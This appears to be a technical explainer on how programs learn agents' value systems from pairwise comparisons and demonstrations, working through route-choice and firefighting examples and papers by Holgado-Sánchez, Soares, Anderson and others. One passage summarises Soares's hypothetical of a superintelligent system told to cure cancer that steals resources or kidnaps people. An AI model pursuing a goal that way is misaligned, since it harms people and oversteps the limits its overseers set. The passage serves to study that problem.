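# Learning agents' value systems from demonstrations and stated preferences

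## What is a value system, and what does learning one involve?

A value system is an agent's ranking of its options, based on a set of values and how much each one matters to that agent. The agent can be a person, an organisation or a program. Learning a value system means inferring that ranking from what the agent does or from the choices it states when asked. Researchers in artificial intelligence study the problem because programs make choices on people's behalf, and people differ in what they would want chosen. A route planner that serves both a commuter in a hurry and a neighbour who worries about emissions should probably give them different routes. Ideally, it could also explain the difference by naming the values involved.

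"Value" here means a named consideration that guides choice, such as safety, comfort or fairness. *A Computational Framework for Human Values* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2024) describes values as abstract concepts that guide behaviour and whose exact meaning varies with context and over time. It builds on work in social psychology by Schwartz and Bilsky, who noted that people use values to select and evaluate behaviour and rank their values by importance.

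Before a program can compare two options on a value such as sustainability, a person or an algorithm has to define how to measure that value, because its name alone doesn't determine which option ranks higher.

### The two-route example

*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the definitions with a driver who can reach a destination by two routes. Route 1 is a short trip through a congested city centre. Route 2 follows the highway, takes slightly longer and burns much less fuel. The relevant values are efficiency and sustainability.

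| | Efficiency | Sustainability | 2 × efficiency + sustainability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route 1 (city centre) | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 |
| Route 2 (highway) | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 |

The two middle columns come from alignment functions, each of which scores how far an option promotes one value. The efficiency score is negative travel time and the sustainability score is negative fuel cost, so numbers nearer to zero are better. The set of alignment functions, one per value, is the grounding. It defines what the values mean in this domain. The same labels would need a different grounding in another domain, such as government policy, where the functions might score the outcomes a policy brings about.

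The last column is for a driver to whom efficiency matters twice as much as sustainability. Doubling the efficiency score and adding the sustainability score gives −5.6 for route 1 and −5.4 for route 2, the highway. This driver therefore takes the highway even though it is slower, because it loses only 0.3 on efficiency, which counts as 0.6 after doubling, and gains 0.8 on sustainability. A weighted sum lets a large gain on a less important value make up for a small loss on a more important one. Some people refuse such trades, and a weighted sum is a poor model of their choices.

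The numbers 2 and 1 are the driver's value weights. By convention value weights are non-negative and sum to 1, so 2 and 1 become 2/3 and 1/3; dividing both by the same positive number leaves the ranking of routes as it was. In general, with m values, an agent's score for an option e is

w₁A₁(e) + w₂A₂(e) + … + wₘAₘ(e),

where A₁ to Aₘ are the alignment functions and w₁ to wₘ the weights. In the example the driver would switch to route 1 only if the weight on efficiency rose above 8/11, or about 0.73.

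Weights mean little unless you know the units of the scores they multiply, so Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues warn readers to interpret them with care. If time were measured in a unit half as long, the efficiency scores would double to −3.6 and −4.2. Weights of 2 and 1 would then give −9.2 for route 1 and −9.6 for route 2, reversing the preference even though nothing about the roads or the driver had changed. A statement such as "she weighs efficiency twice as much" therefore holds only relative to a grounding and its scales.

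Formally, an agent's value system is its ranking of the options, which compares every pair and allows ties (a weak order). A scoring formula is one way to represent that ranking, and many formulas yield the same one. By this definition, a learning program succeeds if it finds any formula that ranks the options as the agent does, even if its scores differ from those the agent would use.

### From single choices to courses of action

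Drivers choose their route one junction at a time, and each choice opens some roads and closes others. The standard mathematical model for such decisions is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of reaching each next state from the current state and action, and a reward function that scores each pair of state and action. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. On a road network, a state can be the stretch of road the car is on, and an action can be the choice of the next stretch. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, which here is a complete drive.

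An ordinary Markov decision process has a single reward function. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues give it one reward function per value and call the result a Markov value decision process. The efficiency reward of a stretch of road is its travel time with a minus sign, the sustainability reward comes from its fuel use in the same way, and the alignment of a whole drive with a value is the sum of that value's rewards along the way:

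A(τ) = R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(sₙ, aₙ),

where τ is the trajectory, each s a state and each a an action. The vector of reward functions thus plays the part of the grounding.

The weights apply as before. Because everything is a sum, we can total each value over the drive and then weight the totals, or weight the rewards on every stretch of road and then add them up, and get the same result. The second method turns an agent's value system into a single reward function, R(s, a) = w₁R₁(s, a) + … + wₘRₘ(s, a), so existing algorithms for single-reward problems apply to it. This is a large part of the reason for assuming a weighted sum.

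### Two kinds of evidence

Evidence about values comes as comparisons or as behaviour. A pairwise comparison is a judgement of which of two options or trajectories is better, either overall or with respect to one value. To connect such judgements to scores, researchers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952:

P(a preferred to b) = exp(A(a)) / (exp(A(a)) + exp(A(b))).

Dividing the numerator and denominator by exp(A(a)) shows that the probability depends only on the difference A(a) − A(b). It is one half when the scores are equal and approaches 1 as this difference grows. A judge who compares the two routes on efficiency alone would pick route 1 with probability 0.57, since its score is higher by 0.3. On sustainability alone, route 2 scores higher by 0.8, so the judge would pick it with probability 0.69.

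Rescaling the weights changes the probability the formula gives, but not the ranking. With weights of 2 and 1, the driver's overall scores differ by 0.2, which gives route 2 a probability of 0.55. With the equivalent weights 2/3 and 1/3, the difference shrinks to about 0.07 and the probability to 0.52. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues interpret the number as a measure of how much better one trajectory is than another, rather than as a probability.

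Learning from behaviour requires a different technique, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). IRL starts from demonstrations, which are recorded trajectories of an agent, and assumes that the agent was trying to maximise an unknown reward. The algorithm searches for a reward function under which the best course of action would match what the agent did.

### Meaning and importance

The learning problem has two tasks. In the first, a program learns the grounding by inferring an alignment function for each value from judgements about that value alone, such as an expert's opinion on which of two drives is more sustainable. In the second, it takes the grounding as fixed and infers a particular agent's value weights from that agent's own choices. The tasks can also be done separately. For example, if a questionnaire had already supplied the grounding, a program could learn only the weights from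 behaviour.

The split captures differences in what people mean by a value such as fairness, which a program would miss if it learned only one overall score per option and predicted choices from that. Osman and d'Inverno describe two communities that considered using uHelp, an app through which people find help with everyday tasks. For a group of single mothers, fairness meant balanced give and take, so nobody should keep asking for help without ever offering any. A group of volunteers who supported older people rejected that definition because the older people would mostly ask for help and seldom offer it. To the volunteers, fairness meant dividing the work evenly among the helpers.

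Suppose three members of such an app must choose between a cap (no one may request more help than they offer) and a rota (tasks go evenly to all volunteers). They care about fairness and ease of use. The cap scores 0.2 for ease of use, and the rota scores 0.6. If fairness means give and take, the cap scores 1 for fairness and the rota scores 0. If it means equal work, these scores are reversed.

| Member | Meaning of fairness | Weight on fairness | Weight on ease | Cap | Rota |
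|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Give and take | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Berta | Equal work | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Carmen | Give and take | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.28 | 0.54 |

Berta and Carmen both prefer the rota, unlike Ana, but for different reasons. Berta disagrees with Ana about what fairness is, while Carmen agrees with Ana about that but cares less about fairness. If a program keeps only the overall scores, the two disagreements look alike because both Berta and Carmen rank the rota above the cap. But they would respond differently if their priorities or options changed. If both came to care more about fairness, Carmen would move towards the cap and Berta would move further away from it. If they were offered a stricter rota that nobody finds easy to use, with an ease score of 0, Berta would still prefer it to the cap, by 0.50 to 0.10, but Carmen would prefer the cap, by 0.28 to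 0.

With enough choices to learn from, a single score for each person and option might predict all of this correctly. But nobody could tell from those scores whether to talk to Berta about definitions or to Carmen about priorities.

### Earlier framings of the problem

The phrase "value learning" is older and broader than this two-part scheme. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, asked how to build a machine that learns what to value, arguing that writing the right goal by hand is difficult if not impossible. His example is a superintelligent system told to cure cancer, whose goal does not rule out stealing resources or kidnapping people. He compared learning values to image recognition. No one can write down a formal test for a cat in a video, but a program can learn one from labelled examples, and perhaps a program could learn to rate outcomes the same way.

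Soares also pointed out that labelled examples can mislead. If a training set rates happy people highly and suffering people poorly but includes no machines that imitate happiness, the system may be unable to tell those machines from happy people. A grounding can go wrong in the same way on a smaller scale. If every fuel-saving drive in the training comparisons uses the highway, a program may learn to equate sustainability with highway driving. Soares had in mind a single rating for each outcome, whereas the research on value systems keeps a separate score for each value and does not claim to solve his whole problem.

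*Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* (Liscio, Lera-Leri et al., 2023) offers a second framing, for systems in which people and software agents interact. It divides value inference into three steps. Value identification finds which values are relevant to a decision, value system estimation works out how each person prioritises them, and aggregation combines the individual results into a value system for the society. In the paper's example, policy makers drafting COVID-19 rules, where freedom and safety conflict, would have to learn that these two values are at stake, how much each citizen cares about each, and what compromise would represent the public.

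Learning value weights corresponds to the estimation step. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* that none of the three steps covers learning the grounding. A program could have information on whether safety matters in a pandemic, and how much it matters to everyone, and still be unable to determine which of two rules is safer. Liscio and colleagues also follow the common usage in which a value system is a ranking of the values themselves, whereas here it is a ranking of options. The two rankings can differ, as with the driver in the route example, who ranks efficiency above sustainability but takes the more sustainable road.

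### Assumptions of the model

The two-task scheme needs a list of values that someone has already identified, and the program cannot add to that list. If a value is missing, the program will attribute choices based on it to other values, because it has to explain every choice with the values on the list. If a driver picks the highway for comfort, and comfort is not on the list, the program will treat the choice as evidence that the driver values sustainability.

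It also assumes that everyone in the group means roughly the same thing by each value. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, defend this by appeal to socialisation, arguing that people who grow up in one social setting absorb a common understanding of its values, even if they endorse those values to different degrees. The usual example is medicine, where terms such as autonomy and beneficence have fairly settled meanings. The assumption also has a practical purpose, because weights can be compared between people only if they apply to the same measurements. But the uHelp groups show that the assumption can fail, and a failure would be hard to notice from choices alone. Suppose a program gave all three members of the imaginary app the give-and-take reading of fairness. Berta's choice of the rota would then be consistent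 only with a fairness weight below 0.29, although her true weight is 0.5. The program would underestimate how much she cares about fairness because she means something different by it.

The remaining assumptions are about how agents choose. Values add up along a trajectory and combine in a weighted sum. No weight is negative, so an agent can be indifferent to a value but not opposed to it. Osman and d'Inverno allow for opposition, with an importance scale that runs from −1 to 1. Options are ranked by how far they promote values, which makes it hard to represent somebody who keeps a promise because it is a promise. Psychologists such as Haidt have also argued that people mostly reach moral judgements by quick intuition. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues accept this. They claim only that a weighted sum may reproduce the outcomes of human deliberation closely enough to be useful, and they leave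 testing this hypothesis on real-world cases to later work.

Perhaps the most demanding assumption is that values determine the choices, and that other considerations only break ties. Real drivers also have habits, errands and passengers. If a driver takes the highway because her sister lives beside it, the program will record that she cares about fuel.

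## How can a program learn what a value means in a given domain?

To learn what sustainability means on a road network, a program needs evidence about sustainability alone. One option is to record somebody who always drives as sustainably as possible and apply inverse reinforcement learning to the recordings. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues illustrate a problem with this approach using a state in which a person can take action a, b or c and always takes a. Every reward function that scores a highest fits this behaviour, however it ranks b and c, so the program cannot learn how b compares with c.

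The missing comparison matters because people usually weigh several values at once. A driver who also cares about time may reject the most sustainable road as too slow and then have to choose between the second and third most sustainable. A grounding that is right only about the best option can't predict that choice. Pairwise comparisons avoid this problem because an expert can judge any two trajectories, including two that nobody would pick.

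### Graded labels

In their work on whole societies, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues define the meaning of a value as an ordering of trajectories, from least to most aligned. An ordering is enough for a single value, but not when an agent combines values. The driver in the two-route example takes the highway only because it gains much more on sustainability than it loses on efficiency. If the two differences had been equal, she would have driven through the city. Someone who knew only which route ranks higher on each value couldn't predict her choice.

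The learned grounding therefore has to rank all trajectories as the true one does for every possible set of weights. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues call two groundings equivalent when they meet this condition. To get there, they train on an unusual kind of label. Each training example consists of two trajectories, τ and τ′, and a number y between 0 and 1 for how much better τ is. The Bradley-Terry formula supplies y from the true alignments of the two trajectories, and turning the formula round gives the exact difference between them:

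A(τ) − A(τ′) = log(y / (1 − y)).

The label comparing the city route with the highway on efficiency is 0.574, which corresponds to a difference of 0.30. A yes-or-no label would be 1 whether the difference was 0.3 or 3.

### The training loop

The program learns one reward function per value, each with its own neural network. The network receives features of a state and action, such as the fuel use of a stretch of road, and returns a reward. The program adds up the rewards along each of the two trajectories and puts the totals into the Bradley-Terry formula. The result, p, is the network's prediction of the label y. A loss function then measures how far the predictions are from the labels:

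L = −(1/|D|) × Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)],

where D is the set of comparisons for the value, |D| is their number and the sum runs over all of them. This is the cross-entropy loss. For the efficiency label of 0.574, a network that scores both routes equally predicts 0.5 and has a loss of 0.693. An overconfident prediction of 0.9 raises the loss to 1.041. The lowest possible loss, 0.682, comes when p is exactly 0.574, so the network can't improve its result by exaggerating a small difference.

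Training (Algorithm 1 in the paper) proceeds as follows:

1. Set the network's parameters to starting values.
2. Choose a batch of comparisons for the value.
3. Compute p for each comparison from the network's current rewards.
4. Adjust the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss on the batch.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a fixed number of training steps.

The program then does the same for the next value. In step 4, the loss changes with the difference between the two scores at a rate of p − y. If the prediction is too low, the adjustment widens the difference; if it is too high, the adjustment narrows it. Each label covers a whole trajectory, but the network can still learn rewards for single steps, because similar steps turn up in many trajectories with different totals. (Anyone who codes the method from the preprint should know that its update formula omits the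 minus sign of the loss. Followed literally, it would make the predictions worse.)

### Ratings from people

Nobody can say that one drive is 0.574 more sustainable than another, so Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues propose that people rate each trajectory in a pair on a scale such as 1 to 5. The program would then use these ratings in the formula in place of the true alignments. A difference of one point gives a label of 0.73, and two points gives 0.88.

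This makes one rating point the unit of alignment, which can distort the comparison between values. Suppose people rate the city route 4 for efficiency and 3 for sustainability, and the highway 3 and 4. These ratings order the routes correctly on both values, but they make a difference of 0.3 in efficiency look the same as a difference of 0.8 in sustainability. With efficiency counting double, the city route scores 11 and the highway 10, so the program would expect the driver to take the city route, when in fact she takes the highway. The experiments don't test ratings, so it is unclear how often human ratings would lead to such errors.

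### What the method guarantees

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prove three propositions about training with exact labels.

Proposition 1 concerns a single value. It assumes that the labels come from a reward function the network can represent, that training reaches the minimum of the loss, and that a chain of comparisons links any two trajectories in the data. Under these conditions, the learned score of every trajectory in the data equals its true score plus the same constant, because each label fixes the difference between two scores. For example, if A is 0.3 above B and B is 0.2 above C, then A must be 0.5 above C, even though nobody compared A and C directly.

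If experts compared city drives only with city drives and mountain drives only with mountain drives, no chain of comparisons would connect the two groups. Each group could then have a different constant, and the program would have no basis for comparing a city drive with a mountain one.

Proposition 2 shows that the leftover constant is harmless, because adding a fixed amount to every trajectory's efficiency score leaves all rankings unchanged, whatever weights an agent uses. Multiplying the scores for every value by the same positive number also leaves rankings unchanged. But doubling only the efficiency scores would change how efficiency trades off against sustainability. Exact labels prevent this because they fix the size of every difference, but it can still happen with ratings. If people rated efficiency from 1 to 5 and sustainability from 1 to 10, and used the full range of both scales,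 sustainability would count for about twice as much as it should.

Both results cover only trajectories that appear in the comparisons. Proposition 3 extends the guarantee to all trajectories when the true reward is a weighted sum of p known features. In that case, comparisons among p + 1 well-chosen trajectories are enough to recover the reward exactly. Each trajectory can be plotted as a point whose coordinates are the totals of each feature along it. The trajectories are well chosen if, with one feature, the two points differ; with two features, the three points do not lie on a line; and with three features, the four points do not lie in a plane.

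Four drives, compared in six pairs, could therefore teach a program what sustainability means on a road network with three features. In practice, nobody knows in advance that the reward has this simple form or which trajectories to choose, and the experiments used thousands of comparisons.

### Firefighters and Roadworld

Firefighters, the first of the two simulated test domains, models a fire in a high-rise building. An agent can evacuate occupants, contain the fire, attack it aggressively, prepare equipment or update its knowledge of the building. The state records the fire's intensity, the number of occupants, the equipment, and the firefighter's knowledge and health. The two values are professionalism, which means following good practice, and proximity, which means saving as many lives as possible even under hard conditions. Updating poor knowledge scores 1.0 for professionalism and −0.5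 for proximity. Containing a fire scores 0.8 for professionalism and 0.2 for proximity. Any action that leaves the firefighter incapacitated scores −1 for both.

In the published article by Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, this domain has five actions and 400 states, which matches the number of possible combinations of its five features' values (5 × 5 × 2 × 2 × 4). In the preprint, it has seven actions and 1,200 states, probably because an earlier version let the firefighter move between floors.

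Roadworld uses part of the Shanghai road network, with 714 road segments as its states. At each junction the agent chooses the next segment. The values are sustainability, comfort and efficiency, which the simulation measures as the negatives of fuel use, a discomfort cost and travel time. Each cost is the segment's length times a fixed rate for its type of road. Per unit of length, a primary road costs 12 in fuel, 30 in discomfort and about 14 in time, while a residential road costs 20, 1 and about 67. The program then rescales the costs to a similar size. In this domain, therefore, slower roads count as more comfortable.

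| | Firefighters | Roadworld |
|---|---|---|
| Values | Professionalism, proximity | Sustainability, comfort, efficiency |
| States | 400 (1,200 in the preprint) | 714 |
| Comparisons | 10,000 | 7,000 |
| Pool of trajectories | 9,000 | 2,500 |
| Network | Three hidden layers | One linear layer |
| Agreement with the true ranking | 98.7–99.5% | 100% |

The training data came from a simulated agent that, at each step, took a random action with probability 0.8 and otherwise took the best action for a given value. This gave the program many poor trajectories to compare. Each trajectory had 50 steps, unless a drive reached its destination sooner. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues repeated each experiment ten times with different random seeds.

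They then tested whether the learned groundings would rank trajectories correctly for agents with different priorities. For each of six sets of weights in Firefighters and ten in Roadworld, they took 1,000 random pairs of trajectories and checked whether the learned and true groundings agreed on which was better. They counted scores within 0.04 of each other as a tie, which affected fewer than 7% of the comparisons. The two groundings agreed on every pair in Roadworld. In Firefighters, the lowest average agreement was 98.7%, for agents who cared mostly or only about proximity.

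### Why the test was easy

The simulation computed every label from the true rewards, so the program never had to learn from careless or inconsistent judgments. A human expert who spent one minute on each comparison would need about 167 hours to label 10,000 of them. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues name the limited supply of such data as the main drawback of their approach, and they suggest active learning, in which the program selects the most useful comparisons to have labeled.

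In Roadworld, the inputs also included the quantities that the networks had to learn. The network for each value received a road segment's fuel use, discomfort cost and travel time, and had to learn three non-negative weights that sum to 1. For sustainability, the correct solution put all the weight on fuel use. Real programs would rarely have an input feature that coincides with the value they need to learn.

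Firefighters was harder because its rewards follow rules that depend on the situation. The network's output range explains why the learned rewards were close to the true ones in absolute terms. All the trajectories had 50 steps, so adding the same amount to the reward for every step would not have changed how they ranked. But the network could only return rewards between −1 and 1, and the true rewards span that whole range, which left no room for such a shift.

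High agreement with the true grounding also can't show that the grounding was a good account of the value. In the preprint's reward table, an evacuation loses 0.1 in professionalism if the firefighter knows the building well. The description of the domain implies the opposite, that evacuating is less professional when the firefighter knows little. This looks like a mistake in a hand-written rule. A network trained on labels from that table would learn the mistake and still do well, because the test measures agreement with the table.

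### Learning duties from cases

An older approach starts from verdicts on particular cases. Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, describe a program that works out ethical principles in conversation with ethicists. The ethicist describes two possible actions, names the ethically relevant features, scores in whole numbers how far each action satisfies or violates the duty corresponding to each feature, and states which action is right. The program then looks for a rule that fits all the verdicts so far.

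One example is a car that can take control from its driver. In one case, there is an object ahead and the driver moves into a clear lane. Leaving the driver in control satisfies the duty to respect autonomy (+1), while taking over violates it (−1), and the two actions are equal on preventing a collision and staying in lane. An ethicist says the car should not take over. The program starts with a rule that accepts every preference and tightens it just enough to exclude the wrong answer. Under the resulting rule, an action is preferable if it is no more than 1 point worse on autonomy than the alternative.

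In the next case, the driver keeps drifting out of the lane with nothing ahead, and the ethicist says the car should take over. That action is 2 points worse on autonomy, so the old rule rejects it. The program adds an alternative condition, so that an action is now preferable if it is either at least 1 point better on staying in lane or no more than 1 point worse on both staying in lane and autonomy.

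GenEth's handling of contradictions is its most relevant feature for learning what a value means. The program detects when two cases are described by identical numbers but have opposite verdicts. Either one of the verdicts is wrong or the description has left something out, in which case the ethicist can add a feature or use a wider range of degrees. In one case, a bale of hay is in the road and a vehicle close behind will run into the car if it brakes suddenly. The ethicist needed a scale from −2 to 2 for collisions and imminent harm, where −1 to 1 had been enough before.

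GenEth doesn't learn an alignment function, however. Ethicists supply the scores, and the program learns how to combine them. In each new situation, a person or another program still has to decide, for example, that taking control would violate autonomy to degree 1. The neural networks in Firefighters and Roadworld compute such scores directly from a description of the situation.

### Asking professionals and users

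User studies can supply the alignment functions themselves. According to Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, Rodríguez-Soto and colleagues inferred such functions in healthcare for four principles of medical ethics: beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues regard this as learning from highly structured demonstrations. Osman and d'Inverno report work on the same four values with doctors at Hospital del Mar in Barcelona, aimed at building a program that gives feedback on how well medical decisions align with those values.

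Osman and d'Inverno express the meaning of a value as properties that a computer can check. These properties are easy to inspect, but people still have to settle the details. For the uHelp app, they give two versions of fairness as balanced give and take. One compares a member's requests for help with the number of times the member offered to help. The other compares them with the number of times someone chose the member to help. The versions differ for a member who often volunteers but is rarely picked, because only the first counts every offer. A program can't infer from the word "fairness" which version the users want.

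### Which options count as similar

Wherever its labels come from, a program has to extend them to situations that nobody judged, and the result depends on which situations it treats as similar. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, tested whether a program learns values better if its similarity judgements resemble people's. They wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as picking up illegal items at the post office, and collected human judgements of how similar the actions were. People also rated each action from 0 to 100 on ten aspects of human values, including ethics, honesty and fairness. The program had to learn the average of 20 people's ratings.

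The learning program received a fixed table of similarities from a language model and could change only how it mapped actions to scores. It first learned by trial and error from 25 of the actions over 1,000 steps, then chose among the other 25 without further feedback. For morality, Wynn and colleagues compared tables from 16 text-embedding models and four GPT models. With tables closer to the human judgements, the program chose better actions and took fewer that people had rated below 50, both during learning and on the new actions. The results for the other values were mostly similar.

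In a simulated version of the experiment, a program that relied on similarities too far from the true ones did worse than one that learned about each action separately. The mathematical analysis also suggests that errors in the similarities between old and new actions do more damage than errors in the similarities among old ones. This matters when choosing features for a grounding. For example, a program that treats a new bus lane as similar to a motorway because both are fast may give the bus lane the wrong sustainability score, even if it fits every label in its data.

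Difficulty was the only one of the ten ratings for which human-like similarities had no statistically significant effect on how well the program judged new actions. Wynn and colleagues suspect that difficulty depends too much on a person's own abilities to have a shared meaning. If so, the average of 20 people's ratings is a poor thing for the program to learn.

### Who should supply the labels?

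Anderson and Anderson would rely on a consensus of ethicists. They argue that ethicists agree on many particular cases, that people agree more easily on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat each other, and that machines shouldn't make decisions that ethicists disagree about. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues rely on experts from the society in question and warn that a biased choice of representatives would bias the grounding. Wynn and colleagues used ratings from English-speaking internet users in the United States and caution against treating those ratings as a benchmark of morality.

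Expertise is a good reason to ask firefighters about professionalism, but a weaker reason to ask ethicists what fairness means in a neighbourhood app. The volunteers who helped older people rejected balanced give and take because they knew how their own community worked, and an outside panel might not have known this. When a value's meaning depends on local arrangements, the people affected by the program's decisions should probably have a say in what it means. They may also need to be asked again later, because a fixed set of comparisons won't reflect changes in that meaning.

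If the people supplying labels disagree about what a value means, training on their pooled answers produces a compromise that may suit none of them. For example, the cap on requests scores 1 point higher than the rota if fairness means give and take, and 1 point lower if it means equal work, so the label for the cap is 0.73 under the first meaning and 0.27 under the second. If equal numbers of people hold each view, a prediction of 0.5 minimizes the loss, and the program learns that the cap and the rota are equally fair.

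That error then carries over to the weights. Ana, who believes in give and take, chooses the cap even though the rota is easier to use. The pooled grounding rates the two as equally fair, so no weights on fairness and ease of use can explain her choice. Berta's choice of the rota fits any weights, so it doesn't show how much she cares about fairness.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that a program could approximate the graded label by combining many people's yes-or-no answers about each pair, but this runs into a similar difficulty. If 57% of people call one drive more sustainable, everyone might see a slight difference, or two groups might see large differences in opposite directions. The program can tell these cases apart only if it records who gave which answer and several people judge the same pairs. Anderson and Anderson would then ask whether those who disagree are considering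 different features, seeing different degrees of the same features, or giving them different weights. The value weights should reflect only the last kind of disagreement.

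## How are importance weights recovered from behaviour?

Once the grounding is fixed, a program only has to learn the value weights. A driver who cares about efficiency and sustainability has two weights, however large the road network. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues infer these weights from the agent's behaviour, without asking it to compare anything, and they expect recordings of behaviour to be fairly easy to collect.

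The method is maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008. The program starts with initial weights, computes how an agent with those weights would behave, compares the result with the observed agent's behaviour, and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference.

### From weights to behaviour

The comparison requires a model of how weights lead to choices. If the model assumed that agents always take the best action, a single careless turn could rule out a driver's true weights. Maximum-entropy IRL allows for mistakes but makes costly ones rare. On a road network, where every action has a certain outcome, the probability of a trajectory τ is

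P(τ) = exp(w₁A₁(τ) + … + wₘAₘ(τ)) / Z,

where Z is the sum of the same exponential over all possible trajectories. With only two trajectories, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. Many other distributions would give the same average alignment with each value. This one has the highest entropy, which means that it spreads probability as evenly as those averages allow.

A city has too many routes to list, so the program works backwards from the end of the trip, a procedure called soft value iteration:

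Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + the expected V of the next state,

V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a)), summed over the actions available in s.

The agent takes action a with probability exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)). If a driver at a junction can take one of two roads, with Q equal to 1 and 0, V is 1.31 and the driver takes the better road with probability 0.73.

### The update rule

Algorithm 2 in the paper by Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues proceeds as follows:

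1. Choose a starting weight between 0 and 1 for each value.
2. Count how often the agent takes each action in each state. Call this μ(s, a).
3. Use the current weights to combine the value rewards into a single reward.
4. Compute the policy for that reward by soft value iteration. (A policy gives the probability of each action in each state.)
5. Compute how often this policy would take each action in each state. Call this μ̂(s, a).
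6. Update the weights: w ← w − (λ/b) × Σ (μ̂(s, a) − μ(s, a)) × R(s, a).
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 for a fixed number of training steps.

In step 6, w is the list of weights, R(s, a) is the list of value rewards, and the sum runs over all states and actions. The learning rate λ sets the size of the update. The algorithm doesn't define b, which was the batch size in Algorithm 1, but here it only rescales the update. The paper writes the last factor as the derivative of the combined reward with respect to the weights, which for a weighted sum is R(s, a).

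Multiplying the agent's visit counts by the efficiency rewards and summing gives the average efficiency of its drives, and the predicted counts give the predicted average in the same way. The rule raises the weight on efficiency if the agent's drives are more efficient than predicted and lowers it if they are less efficient. The weights stop changing when the two averages match for every value.

*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) also describes weight learning as matching expected totals, and points out that a reward of zero everywhere can explain an agent's behaviour. The maximum-entropy model rules out the zero reward for any agent with visible preferences, because a zero reward would predict random choices. *A proof of convergence of inverse reinforcement learning for multi-objective optimization* (Kitaoka and Eto, 2023) proves that this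 kind of learning converges with gradient descent, the type of update used in step 6.

### A driver who takes the highway on 60% of days

The two-route example reduces the whole procedure to one choice. Suppose a driver takes the highway on 60% of days, and let w be the weight on efficiency and 1 − w the weight on sustainability. The highway scores 0.3 lower on efficiency and 0.8 higher on sustainability, so its overall advantage is

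−0.3w + 0.8(1 − w) = 0.8 − 1.1w.

If the program starts with equal weights, the advantage is 0.25 and the predicted share of highway days is 56%. The real driver takes the highway more often, so the update lowers the efficiency weight and raises the sustainability weight. The prediction reaches 60% when

0.8 − 1.1w = log(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.405,

which gives w = 0.36. The driver seems to care nearly twice as much about sustainability as about efficiency. But this conclusion depends heavily on assumptions that have nothing to do with the driver.

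| Assumption or observation changed | Weight on efficiency |
|---|---|
| None | 0.36 |
| Choices twice as sensitive to the scores | 0.54 |
| Choices ten times as sensitive | 0.69 |
| Choices half as sensitive | None fits (−0.01) |
| Time measured in units half as long | 0.28 |
| Highway taken on 50% of days | 0.73 |
| Highway taken on 70% of days | None fits (−0.04) |

The sensitivity, which the standard model sets to 1, multiplies the difference in scores in the logistic formula. A driver with a higher sensitivity rarely picks the lower-scoring route, so if she still divides her days between the two routes, their scores must be nearly equal. Her weight must then be close to 0.73, the weight at which the original driver would switch.

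Requiring the weights to sum to 1 matters just as much, because otherwise different weights can predict the same behaviour. For example, weights of 4.05 on efficiency and 2.03 on sustainability also predict 60%, but they describe someone who cares twice as much about efficiency as about sustainability. Algorithm 2 as printed has no step that makes the weights sum to 1. Applied to this example with small steps, it would settle on weights that predict 60% but depend on where it started. If it started from equal weights of 0.5, it would reach about 0.44 on efficiency and 0.67 on sustainability. If it started with 1 on efficiency and 0 on sustainability, it would reach about 0.71 and 0.77.

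Fixing the sensitivity and requiring the weights to sum to 1 can produce badly wrong weights for a decisive agent. The original driver has a weight of 2/3 on efficiency and always takes the highway. With a sensitivity of 1, the model can predict at most 69% highway days, and only when all the weight is on sustainability. The best fit would therefore give efficiency a weight of 0.

One remedy is to learn the sensitivity as well. In *Weighted Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bui, Mai and Jaillet (2022) add a function to the model that captures how random the expert's choices are, and learn it along with the reward. They report better results than earlier algorithms on both human and simulated demonstrations. For the driver, this would require observing more than one kind of trip. Suppose she makes a second trip on which the highway scores 0.5 lower than the other route on efficiency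 and 0.5 higher on sustainability, and she takes it half the time. The two routes must then score equally for her overall, so her efficiency weight is 0.5, and the 60% on the first trip implies a sensitivity of about 1.6.

The model also treats all variation in her behaviour as noise. If she takes the city route on two weekdays out of five because she has early meetings on those days, her priorities change with the circumstances, and the weight of 0.36 is wrong for both kinds of day.

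The last two rows of the table show how much the estimated weight depends on the amount of data. Six highway days out of ten give a weight of 0.36, five give 0.73, and seven give zero. Even after 100 days, the standard error of the weight would be about 0.19.

### The Firefighters experiment

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested Algorithm 2 on six simulated firefighters with different weights on professionalism and proximity. They used the true grounding in one test and the grounding the program had learned from comparisons in another, and ran each test ten times. With the true grounding, the program recovered every weight to three decimal places. The table shows the results with the learned grounding. "Agreement" is the share of 1,000 random pairs of trajectories that the learned and true value systems ranked the same way.

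| True weights (professionalism, proximity) | Learned weights | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 0.001, 1.000 | 99.2% |
| 0.2, 0.8 | 0.201, 0.800 | 99.5% |
| 0.4, 0.6 | 0.401, 0.601 | 99.3% |
| 0.6, 0.4 | 0.601, 0.401 | 99.6% |
| 0.8, 0.2 | 0.800, 0.201 | 99.4% |
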